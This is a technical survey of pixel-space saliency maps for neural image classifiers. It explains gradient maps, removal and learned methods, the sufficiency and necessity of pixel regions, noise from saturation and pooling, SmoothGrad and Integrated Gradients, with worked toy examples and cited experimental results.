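# Saliency maps in pixel space for image classifiers

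## What a saliency map is and what changes when an image has many pixels

A saliency map is an array with one number for each pixel of an image, measuring how much that pixel matters to an image classifier's output. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "beagle" or "washbasin". Each map is for one image, one classifier and one class, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has one map for the dog class and another for the cat class. Most software displays the map as a heatmap over the image. Many authors call it an attribution map.

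Researchers make these maps because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which polar bears are the only class that appears with snow. A classifier could get every polar bear right by detecting snow. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, deliberately created a similar problem by training a network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the corner of every automobile picture in the training set. The network reached 98.0% accuracy on test images with the square and 63.0% on test images without it. When he computed saliency maps for the marked images, the highest value fell inside that corner 96.0% of the time, compared with 0.0% for a network trained without the square. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier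 uses, as opposed to what a person finds plausible. The maps that highlighted the corner were therefore faithful, even though a person would expect a good map of a car to highlight the car.

Birchfield's images have 32 by 32 pixels. Many classifiers take images with about fifty times as many pixels, and most of the problems with saliency maps in pixel space come from that increase.

### Notation

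Let $x$ be a colour image of height $H$ and width $W$. It has $n = HW$ pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it consists of $3n$ numbers. Let $x_i$ be the colour values at pixel $i$.

A forward pass is one evaluation of the network on one image. It produces a raw value $z_c(x)$ for each class $c$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp z_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp z_k(x)}.$$

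The class score $f_c(x)$ stands for either the logit or the probability where the difference does not matter. It sometimes matters because the probability of "beagle" can rise when the logit for "beagle" goes up or when the logits of the other classes go down. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) chose the logit for this reason when they generated images that maximise a class score.

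A backward pass applies the chain rule from the class score back through the layers to the input. This gives the gradient $\nabla f_c(x)$, which has one partial derivative for each of the $3n$ input numbers.

A mask $m$ assigns each position a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, the share of that pixel to keep. A network of fixed input size cannot take an image with holes in it, so something has to go where the removed pixels were. Call this the fill, $a$; it may be black, the mean colour or a blurred copy of the image. The masked image is

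$$\Phi(x, m) = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot a,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. If every $m_i$ is 0 or 1, the mask simply picks out a set of pixels $R$, and $x_R$ denotes the image that keeps $R$ and fills the rest. The saliency map itself is $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, with one value per position, so a method that computes something for each colour channel must merge three values into one. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude of the three.

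### Fifty thousand pixels and one score

Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Such an image has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. Some newer networks take larger images. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) computes maps at 518 by 518, which is 268,324 pixels. A forward pass returns one score per class whatever the image size, so a saliency map for one class divides a single number among all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

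Removing one pixel should hardly affect a classifier's output, since the pixel covers only about 0.002% of the image and a classifier that sensitive would be of little use. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) makes this point against methods that remove one input at a time, and removes patches of connected pixels instead. Removing a patch changes the score enough to measure, but the measurement doesn't show how much each pixel in the patch contributed.

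Neighbouring pixels also carry much the same information. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) relies on this to train a network, hiding a random 75% of an image's patches and having the network rebuild them from the rest. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) traces the effect to local correlation, which makes the pixels along a patch's edge the most useful ones for reconstructing the patches next to it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the inputs in every ImageNet picture with a constant and trained a new network on the result. It still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on intact pictures. Because the new network was trained on the altered pictures, its accuracy reflects the redundancy of the images, and a network trained on intact pictures may use them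 quite differently.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours to estimate how many variables it takes to describe the images in a dataset. For ImageNet, they got between 26 and 43. The estimate depends on assumptions about how the images are distributed, which they could check only on artificial images. Even if it is off by a factor of ten, pixels in photographs are far from varying independently. It is therefore often hard to decide which pixels a saliency map should credit. If ten adjacent pixels all show the same edge, removing any one leaves nine that still show it, and the classifier's output provides no basis for crediting one over another.

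The obvious remedy is to test pixels in combination, but there are too many combinations to try them all. An image with 50,176 positions has $2^{50{,}176}$ subsets of pixels, a number with 15,105 digits. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) judged that a search over single pixels would take too much computation, so they cut each image into a 7 by 7 grid. That still leaves $2^{49}$ subsets, and trying them all for one image would take about 18,000 years at a thousand forward passes per second, so they tested a small, guided selection.

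Adding pixels from the original image to a subset that gives the classifier's original output can change that output, so one success does not remove the need to test the larger sets that contain it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a small set of pixels is enough for a network to output "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the output to "adolescent newt", and the whole photograph gives "ladybug" again. Kelly and Chockler also prove that the exact versions of several such subset problems are co-NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and practical methods all approximate.

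### Gradients, removal and learned maps

Gradient methods measure a pixel's importance by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues describe the pixels with large derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most. A forward pass returns too few numbers to give every pixel its own importance, but one backward pass returns all 150,528 derivatives. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) notes that the method needs access to the network's parameters. In pixel space, the raw result is also noisy.

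Removal methods replace some pixels with a fill, run the classifier again and record how much the score changes. The simplest versions need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work when its internals are inaccessible. However, each altered image requires another forward pass, and the result depends on the fill. A related group of methods adjusts a whole mask step by step until it preserves or destroys the score.

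Learned methods train a second network, the explainer, to output saliency maps for a given classifier. Dabkowski and Gal built one that takes an image and a class and returns a mask in one forward pass. It handles more than a hundred 224 by 224 images per second on a standard graphics card, whereas optimising a mask separately for each image normally takes more than 100 iterations. This approach is called amortisation because the explainer is trained once, after which each explanation takes little computation. However, the explainer is separate from the classifier and can make errors of its own.

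### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

Two saliency maps of the same image can differ and both be correct, because "how much a pixel matters" can mean several things. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on what varying the input means. It could mean changing a pixel slightly, removing it, or removing everything else.

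Sensitivity is how much the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. The gradient measures this at the given image.

Pixels are necessary for a classification if removing them prevents it. Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest destroying region as the smallest region of the image whose removal prevents a confident classification. With a confidence threshold $\tau$, this is the smallest $R$ for which $f_c(x_{\bar R}) < \tau$, where $\bar R$ is everything outside $R$.

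Sufficiency reverses the test by checking whether a region's pixels are enough on their own. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest $R$ that by itself still allows a confident classification, meaning $f_c(x_R) \ge \tau$. Shitole and colleagues set $\tau$ at 90% of the probability that the full image gets. Fong and Vedaldi call the earlier search the deletion game and this one the preservation game.

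A classifier with two pixels is enough to pull the questions apart. This one comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

and take the image $(1, 1)$, with 0 as the fill. The score is 1. The sum is 2, well above the point where the function goes flat, so a small change to either pixel does nothing and both derivatives are zero. Removing the first pixel gives $f(0, 1) = 1$ and removing the second gives $f(1, 0) = 1$, so again nothing happens. Only $f(0, 0) = 0$ destroys the score.

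| What one computes at (1, 1) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the score | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in the score when this pixel alone goes | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient region (1 = inside) | 1 | 0 |
| The other smallest sufficient region | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest destroying region | 1 | 1 |

All five rows are correct. The derivatives are zero because a small change to either pixel has no effect. Reading them as measures of importance would wrongly imply that the classifier uses neither pixel. The two sufficient regions are equally good, so if a method returns only one of them, the choice is arbitrary.

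If the rule is instead $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the classifier needs both pixels. At $(1, 1)$ the score is again 1, but both derivatives are now 1. Removing either pixel brings the score to 0, so the smallest destroying region has shrunk to one pixel and the smallest sufficient region has grown to two.

This exchange occurs because a destroying region generally has to overlap every sufficient region. Kelly and Chockler prove this for classifiers whose score never drops when pixels are added. For such a classifier, removing a region $R$ that doesn't touch a sufficient region $Q$ leaves all of $Q$ in place, so the score survives and $R$ isn't a destroying region. The more separate places in an image hold enough evidence, the more one has to remove. Dabkowski and Gal show this on a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region contains part of one face and some whiskers, which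 a person would struggle to recognise, but the classifier gives it over 90% for "seal". The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove all the evidence for seals. Adding pixels can lower a real classifier's score, as the ladybug showed, so destroying regions only tend to overlap every sufficient region.

Some photographs behave like the first toy. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports cases in which a small patch is enough to classify an object, yet removing it does not lower the network's confidence. Shitole and colleagues found that for 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 10 or fewer of the 49 patches kept the confidence above their threshold. They report an average of about two sufficient regions per image that share no patch, but they also report that 79% of images have exactly one, which would make the average lower. The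 opposite also happens. For one image in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), keeping the best 15% of the area scores higher than the entire picture, and removing about 20% has much the same effect as removing everything.

The size of a sufficient set depends on the criterion for sufficiency. Kelly and Chockler require only that the class remain the top prediction when all other pixels are set to black, and their sets average 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image. For one photograph of a washbasin, the set preserves the right class, but the confidence drops from 0.6 for the whole photograph to 0.04. Their sets are minimal in the sense that no smaller set within them is sufficient, though a smaller sufficient set may exist elsewhere in the image.

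Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels complete if it is sufficient and removing it changes the class, and no smaller set inside it meets both conditions. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same two conditions to medical images. In the first toy example, the only complete set is the entire two-pixel image, although one pixel would have been enough for the score.

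## The gradient of the class score, and why it is noisy in pixel space

One of the earliest ways to make a saliency map, and still about the cheapest, is to differentiate the class score with respect to the image. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear classifier, whose score is $w \cdot x + b$. The size of each weight is then the amount by which the score changes per unit change in that input value. A deep network's score is far from linear, but close to a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient:

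$$f_c(x + \delta) \approx f_c(x) + \nabla f_c(x) \cdot \delta.$$

To make the map, a forward pass computes the logit $z_c(x)$ and a backward pass computes its derivatives. Each pixel then gets the largest absolute value among its three:

$$s_i = \max_{k \in \{R, G, B\}} \left| \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_{i,k}} \right|.$$

The absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if brightened looks the same as one that would lower it. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps of ten cropped and reflected copies of each test image, so their published maps are somewhat smoother than those from a single backward pass.

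A gradient map takes very little time to compute. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.78 seconds for 100 ImageNet images, with ResNet50, a common convolutional network, on an Nvidia T4 graphics card. RISE, a removal method that runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of each image, took 626 seconds but scored higher on the paper's measure of faithfulness, at 0.41 compared with 0.18 for the plain gradient. That measure tracks the class probability as pixels are added back to a blank image, starting with the most important according to the map, and subtracts the class probability as pixels are removed from the image in the same order.

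High gradients tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest with a system trained without bounding boxes. Its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with them. However, they used the map only as a starting point. The top 5% of pixels supplied a sample of the object's colours, the bottom 30% supplied a sample of the background's, and a colour segmentation program used these samples to fill in the rest. This shows that the map is roughly in the right place, which is a much weaker claim than that the individual pixel values are meaningful.

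### Many small derivatives add up

Some of the trouble would remain even if the classifier were linear and the gradient therefore exact. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let the score be a weighted sum of all 150,528 values in which every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. Moving one value across its entire range changes the score by 0.01. Moving every value by $1/255$, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, changes it by

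$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9,$$

provided each value moves in the direction of its weight's sign. If the score is a logit and the other logits stay where they are, that multiplies the odds of the class by about 365, and nobody could see the difference between the two images. With random directions the changes mostly cancel, and the typical effect is only about 0.015. The saliency map for this classifier is a uniform grey, because every derivative has size 0.01. It is perfectly correct, and there is no important pixel for it to pick out.

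*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) gives this as one of two explanations for adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small to see that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The gradient is closely related to these perturbations because it is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves a result similar to the linear case for a wide class of networks at the start of training. If an image consists of $d$ numbers, each derivative of a logit has a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, while the sum of their absolute values grows as $\sqrt{d}$. This is because engineers give each initial weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs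 its neuron receives, to keep signals from growing or fading between layers. A single neuron connected to all $d$ values then has weights of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, whose absolute values add up to around $\sqrt{d}$. For 150,528 values, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.0026, so the weights of 0.01 in the example are on the large side. With weights of 0.0026, the same invisible change would move the score by about 1.5.

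The proof does not cover trained networks, so they also ran an experiment. They enlarged the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained a separate network at each size. Copying pixels adds no information, and accuracy did not depend on the size, but the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Between the smallest and the largest images, the number of values rises 64-fold and the sum about eightfold, so the average absolute derivative per value falls to roughly an eighth. A larger image therefore spreads the same evidence over more pixels, each with a weaker signal, while the classifier becomes more sensitive to coordinated changes across many pixels.

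Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap widened with image size. They suggest that, away from the training images, a network's gradients tend to return towards what they were before training. People mostly want saliency maps for new images, so results about untrained networks may be more relevant than they seem.

### Saturation

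Saturation is the levelling off that left both derivatives of the two-pixel classifier $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at zero. Softmax adds a flat stretch of its own. Differentiating the probability gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k\right),$$

and when the classifier is 99.9% sure of class $c$, the other probabilities sum to 0.001, so the whole gradient is about a thousandth of the typical difference between two logit gradients.

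With two classes, at least, the small factor multiplies every pixel's gradient equally, so it disappears when the software rescales the map for display. But it lowers the ratio of signal to noise. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that the gradient of the loss is close to zero for confident classifications, so noise from the randomness of training can easily overwhelm it. Using the logit avoids the flat part of softmax but not saturation further inside the network. Most networks consist largely of rectifiers, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. A rectifier at zero contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a larger change to the pixels would switch it on.

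### Depth and shattered gradients

A network of rectifiers is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps wherever one piece meets the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied these jumps in simple networks with one input, one output and 200 rectifiers in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between $-2$ and $2$. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

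They explain this by counting paths. The derivative is a sum over all paths through the network on which every neuron is active. For two typical inputs, half the neurons in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. A neuron that is active for the first input therefore has an even chance of being active for the second, so over $L$ layers the two inputs share $1/2^L$ of their active paths. The correlation between the two gradients is also $1/2^L$, which is about one in 17 million at 24 layers.

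Residual networks such as ResNet50 have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that part of the signal bypasses the layer. Skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales activity between layers, together slow the decay to about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales each layer's contribution. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$. Balduzzi and colleagues also found that in convolutional networks given CIFAR-10 images, the structure in the gradients quickly disappeared with depth in plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in residual ones.

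If the gradients of two nearly identical images have little in common, a saliency map applies to one exact image and barely to others like it. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* still cited shattering in 2026 as a reason why gradient-based maps can be inconsistent or unstable. The original work supports this less strongly than the citation suggests. Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why deep networks are hard to train. Their analysis applies to networks before training, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. The $1/2^L$ result also concerns two inputs that share only a quarter of their active neurons, whereas two copies of a photograph that differ by a little noise would share many more. Shattering probably contributes to the noise in a trained classifier's maps, but the theorem doesn't quantify how much.

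Depth can make derivatives larger as well as more erratic. Elliott and colleagues point out that because a network multiplies many matrices together, the effect of a small change in some directions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. This change points along the gradient as long as it stays within one linear piece of the network. When they also penalised changes in the intermediate layers, the altered pixels concentrated on the object, and the localisation error on ImageNet images fell from 46% to 43%. The gain is modest, so either exploding gradients are a minor part of the problem or the penalty removes only some of them.

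### Patterns left by pooling, striding and patches

Other noise comes from the way networks shrink an image. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small block and drops the others. With 2 by 2 blocks, backpropagation sends the entire derivative to the position that held the largest value and zero to the other three. Average pooling would divide the derivative equally among the four. Striding, in which a filter moves several pixels at a time, has a related effect. If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, it covers every other pixel twice and the ones between them once.

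Muzellec and colleagues traced these patterns by measuring the share of the gradient made up of high frequencies, meaning rapid alternation from one position to the next. In their ResNet50, this share jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so the pattern comes largely from the architecture and is not evidence of what the classifier has learned. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the trained and untrained networks clearly differed on this measure.

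They then filtered out the high frequencies. They chose the cut-off that gave the best faithfulness score on 1,280 images and tested it on 1,280 others.

| Method, on ResNet50 | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Instability under noise (lower is better) | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Plain gradient, filtered | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 0.20 | 0.60 | 368 |
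| RISE | 0.41 | 0.55 | 626 |

Filtering closes almost half the gap to RISE and takes almost no extra time. Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off on the same measure that they report, so some improvement was expected, but instability also fell, and they had not tuned for that. The filter made almost no difference on a third measure (0.40 before and 0.39 after), which checks whether the importance of random sets of pixels matches the drop in the score when those pixels are removed. They think this measure favours high frequencies regardless of content.

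The best cut-offs are low. In one of their examples, the best cut-off is 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering. The filtered map still has 50,176 values but no detail close to the size of a pixel. Much of the improvement therefore comes from giving up pixel resolution.

Filtering helped vision transformers less than convolutional networks, and Muzellec and colleagues suspected that the noise in transformers has a different cause. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each by the same matrix $E$ to get a vector called a token. By the chain rule, the gradient for a patch is $E^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient for its token. Each patch has its own $g$, so the map can change abruptly at the border between patches. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares gradient maps from two ResNets and a transformer, ViT-B/16,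 for pairs of test and training images. Even after averaging over 20 noisy copies, the transformer's maps consistently had a visible grid of patches, often with nearly uniform values inside each one.

A 2026 benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), reports a finer texture on Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. The texture lines up with the windows, though this is an observation by eye without a measurement behind it. *DAVE* (2026) locates a further problem in the derivative itself. In simplified form, one can write a transformer's score as $w(x) \cdot x$, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the image. The product rule then gives

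$$\nabla f(x) = w(x) + J_w(x)^\top x,$$

where $J_w$ contains the derivatives of the weights. The first term is what the network does to this image, and the second is how that would change if the image changed. A plain gradient map mixes the two. *DAVE* drops the second term and averages the first over altered inputs to suppress the rapid fluctuations that remain. Patch grids and shifting weights are quite different from pooling artefacts, so a remedy designed for convolutional networks may not carry over.

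### What softmax leaves undetermined

All of the above takes for granted that the gradient of the logit is the right quantity and asks why it is noisy. Srinivas and Fleuret question that assumption. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for all } c.$$

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g(x)$. If $g(x) = v \cdot x$, where $v$ is a picture of a teapot, a large enough $v$ makes every saliency map show a teapot.

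This works on a full-size network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, without changing its probabilities. The test uses Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map by taking gradients only as far back as a late layer. For a photograph with a soccer ball, the map based on the logit moved to the upper left corner, while the map based on the probability stayed the same.

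Differentiating the probability instead removes this freedom but brings back the saturation of softmax. The gradient can also still change a lot while the output barely changes, as Srinivas and Fleuret describe for the loss. Adding a small, rapid ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change each derivative by as much as $m\epsilon$, and $m$ can be arbitrarily large. Two classifiers that behave almost identically can therefore have very different gradients.

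The gradients of ordinary networks have recognisable structure. Training does not enforce it, because the usual loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. To explain the structure, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that $\exp z_c(x)$ acts as a rough, unnormalised model of how likely an image is among images of class $c$. The gradient of the logit would then point towards more typical images of the class, not necessarily towards the features that separate the class from others.

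To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 so that this implicit model fitted the images better or worse. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean colour and measured the remaining accuracy. The better-fitting network identified unimportant pixels more reliably than the ordinary one, and the worse-fitting network did so less reliably. Surprisingly, the better-fitting network's gradients were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. This fits the idea that the gradient carries information about images in general. It could also mean that the two networks use much the same pixels and that the better-fitting one has a less noisy gradient.

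### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the assumption behind gradient maps, that large gradients mark informative pixels. They made two versions of every image in a dataset, one keeping only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients and the other only the $k$% with the smallest, with all other pixels set to zero. They then trained a new network on each version. If the assumption holds, the first network should be more accurate.

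On CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, ResNets were less accurate using the pixels with the largest gradients than using those with the smallest whenever $k$ was below 40%. For small fully connected networks, the gradient ranking was useful on photographs of house numbers but mostly no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing.

Redundancy among pixels would more likely produce a difference near zero than a negative one, but, as in the retraining experiment by Hooker and colleagues, the new network may not use the same pixels as the old one. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial images in which the part that determines the class is known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern with no information. The trained networks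 reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. Their gradients still highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

They call this feature leakage. The gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. For a simplified version of the dataset, they proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have this problem even when it separates the classes as widely as possible. Its gradients are equally large in every block that ever contains the signal, and zero in the blocks that never do. This setting is far simpler than ImageNet, but if leakage works the same way in photographs, where an animal may appear almost anywhere, it would spread high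 values over much of the image. Smoothing would not remove them, since they aren't random.

### Training the classifier for cleaner gradients

Shah and colleagues got very different results when they ran the same experiments on classifiers with adversarial training, where the training images are altered slightly to make the classifier fail. For these classifiers, pixels with large gradients were the more informative ones on all four datasets, and increasingly so as the alterations became larger. In the two-block images, the gradients highlighted the digit and left out the empty pattern.

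Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer part of an explanation. For small alterations of size $\epsilon$, they show that adversarial training amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\, \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(x) \rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss and the bars denote a measure of the gradient's total size. Under this penalty, sensitivity to a pixel costs something, so a classifier keeps it only where it helps. The linear classifier with 150,528 equal weights would be expensive. In their experiments a stronger penalty weakened the growth of gradients with image size and eventually stopped it, but by that point accuracy had begun to fall. Why the penalty should suppress leakage in particular is a question that Shah and colleagues leave open.

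Srinivas and Fleuret penalised gradient size directly, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.01% to 76.60%. The gradients improved about as much as with their better-fitting image model, which lowered accuracy to 72.20%. They advise against using logit gradients as explanations, except for networks trained in one of these two ways.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, build the saliency map into training. At each step they compute the gradient, replace the pixels with the smallest values with random ones to get a second image $\tilde x$, and minimise

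$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\tilde x)\big).$$

The second term measures how far apart the class probabilities for the two images are, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The network thus learns to ignore pixels with small gradients. The maps became sparser on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of birds, but this proves little because the procedure more or less guarantees it. A better test blacked out the pixels with the highest saliency in images of handwritten digits, where black is a natural fill because the background is already black. Accuracy fell faster after this training, so the highlighted pixels mattered more to the network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one run through the training images) took 75 seconds instead of 24, and training needed slightly more epochs, so the total time more than tripled.

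All of these methods change the classifier, so they suit someone who is about to train one and will accept slower training or a small loss of accuracy. If a classifier is already in use, the cleaner map would describe the changed version rather than the original.

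## Averaging gradients and changing the backward pass

Someone explaining a classifier already in use can still change how the saliency map is computed. Some methods average the gradient over many images, and others change the rules the backward pass uses to carry values through each layer.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, made many copies of an image, added different random noise to each, and averaged the resulting gradients:

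$$\hat s(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla f_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

One experiment tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along a path between two images that a person cannot tell apart. The derivatives fluctuated by a significant fraction of the largest derivative in the image, even though the classifier was right at every step. If derivatives change that quickly, the value at any one point means little, and a local average should be more informative.

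The average estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier's score, $\bar f_c(x)$, defined as the expected score of a noisy copy of $x$. Differentiation and averaging can be swapped, so $\nabla \bar f_c(x)$ is the expected value of $\nabla f_c(x + \varepsilon)$, which SmoothGrad approaches as $N$ grows. This interpretation fails if the software takes absolute values before averaging. The random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies and recommended noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range.

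They judged the maps by eye on 200 random images. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) has since measured the effect on ViT-B/16. Averaging over 50 noisy copies raised the share of the map inside the object's outline from 0.411 to 0.517, and the time per image from 0.02 to 1.12 seconds. But averaging can only remove the parts of the gradient that vary between copies. For the linear classifier with 150,528 equal weights, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so the map stays uniformly grey.

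The noise also pushes some pixel values below black or above white, outside the range of real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these values. It found the problem in almost every map, with a share as high as 12.62%.

### Integrated Gradients

Saturation needs a different average, because all the images near a confidently classified one may lie on the same flat stretch. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a straight line from a starting image $x'$, usually black, to the image $x$. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives each input value

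$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The two-pixel classifier $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ has zero derivatives at $(1, 1)$. On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, both pixels equal $\alpha$, which goes from 0 to 1. Each derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, where $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 1, and 0 after that. The integral of each derivative over $\alpha$ is 0.5, so each pixel gets an attribution of 0.5.

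The two values add up to 1, which is exactly how much the score rises along the line. This property, completeness, holds in general:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x').$$

It makes each value a share of the score, but of a score measured from a particular starting image.

| Classifier | Starting image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
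| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | (0, 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first three rows differ only in the starting image. The last row is for the classifier that needs both pixels, and its map is identical to the one for the classifier that needs just one of the two. Integrated Gradients splits the credit between the pixels, and the split doesn't show whether a pixel was necessary or sufficient.

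With a black starting image, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the input image is black. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the map can therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background. Sundararajan and colleagues want a starting image that scores near zero and contains no signal. They say random noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner edges. A zero score is not enough by itself, because a starting image made by imperceptibly altering a photograph of a microscope to score zero for "elephant" would leave traces of the alteration in the map.

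The argument for using a straight line is based on axioms. Integrating the gradient along some path from $x'$ to $x$ is the only kind of method that always satisfies four conditions. Such a method is complete, gives zero to inputs that the function ignores, gives the same map to any two networks that compute the same function, and is linear, meaning that the map for a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their maps. The straight line is the only single path that also treats interchangeable inputs equally. Averages over several paths can meet all these conditions too, so the axioms do not determine a unique method.

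In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral and usually comes within 5% of it. At the speed Muzellec and colleagues measured for ResNet50, this takes roughly 0.2 to 2.3 seconds per image. Completeness makes the sum easy to check, because the values should add up to the difference in score. If they do not, the sum needs more points.

### An impossibility theorem

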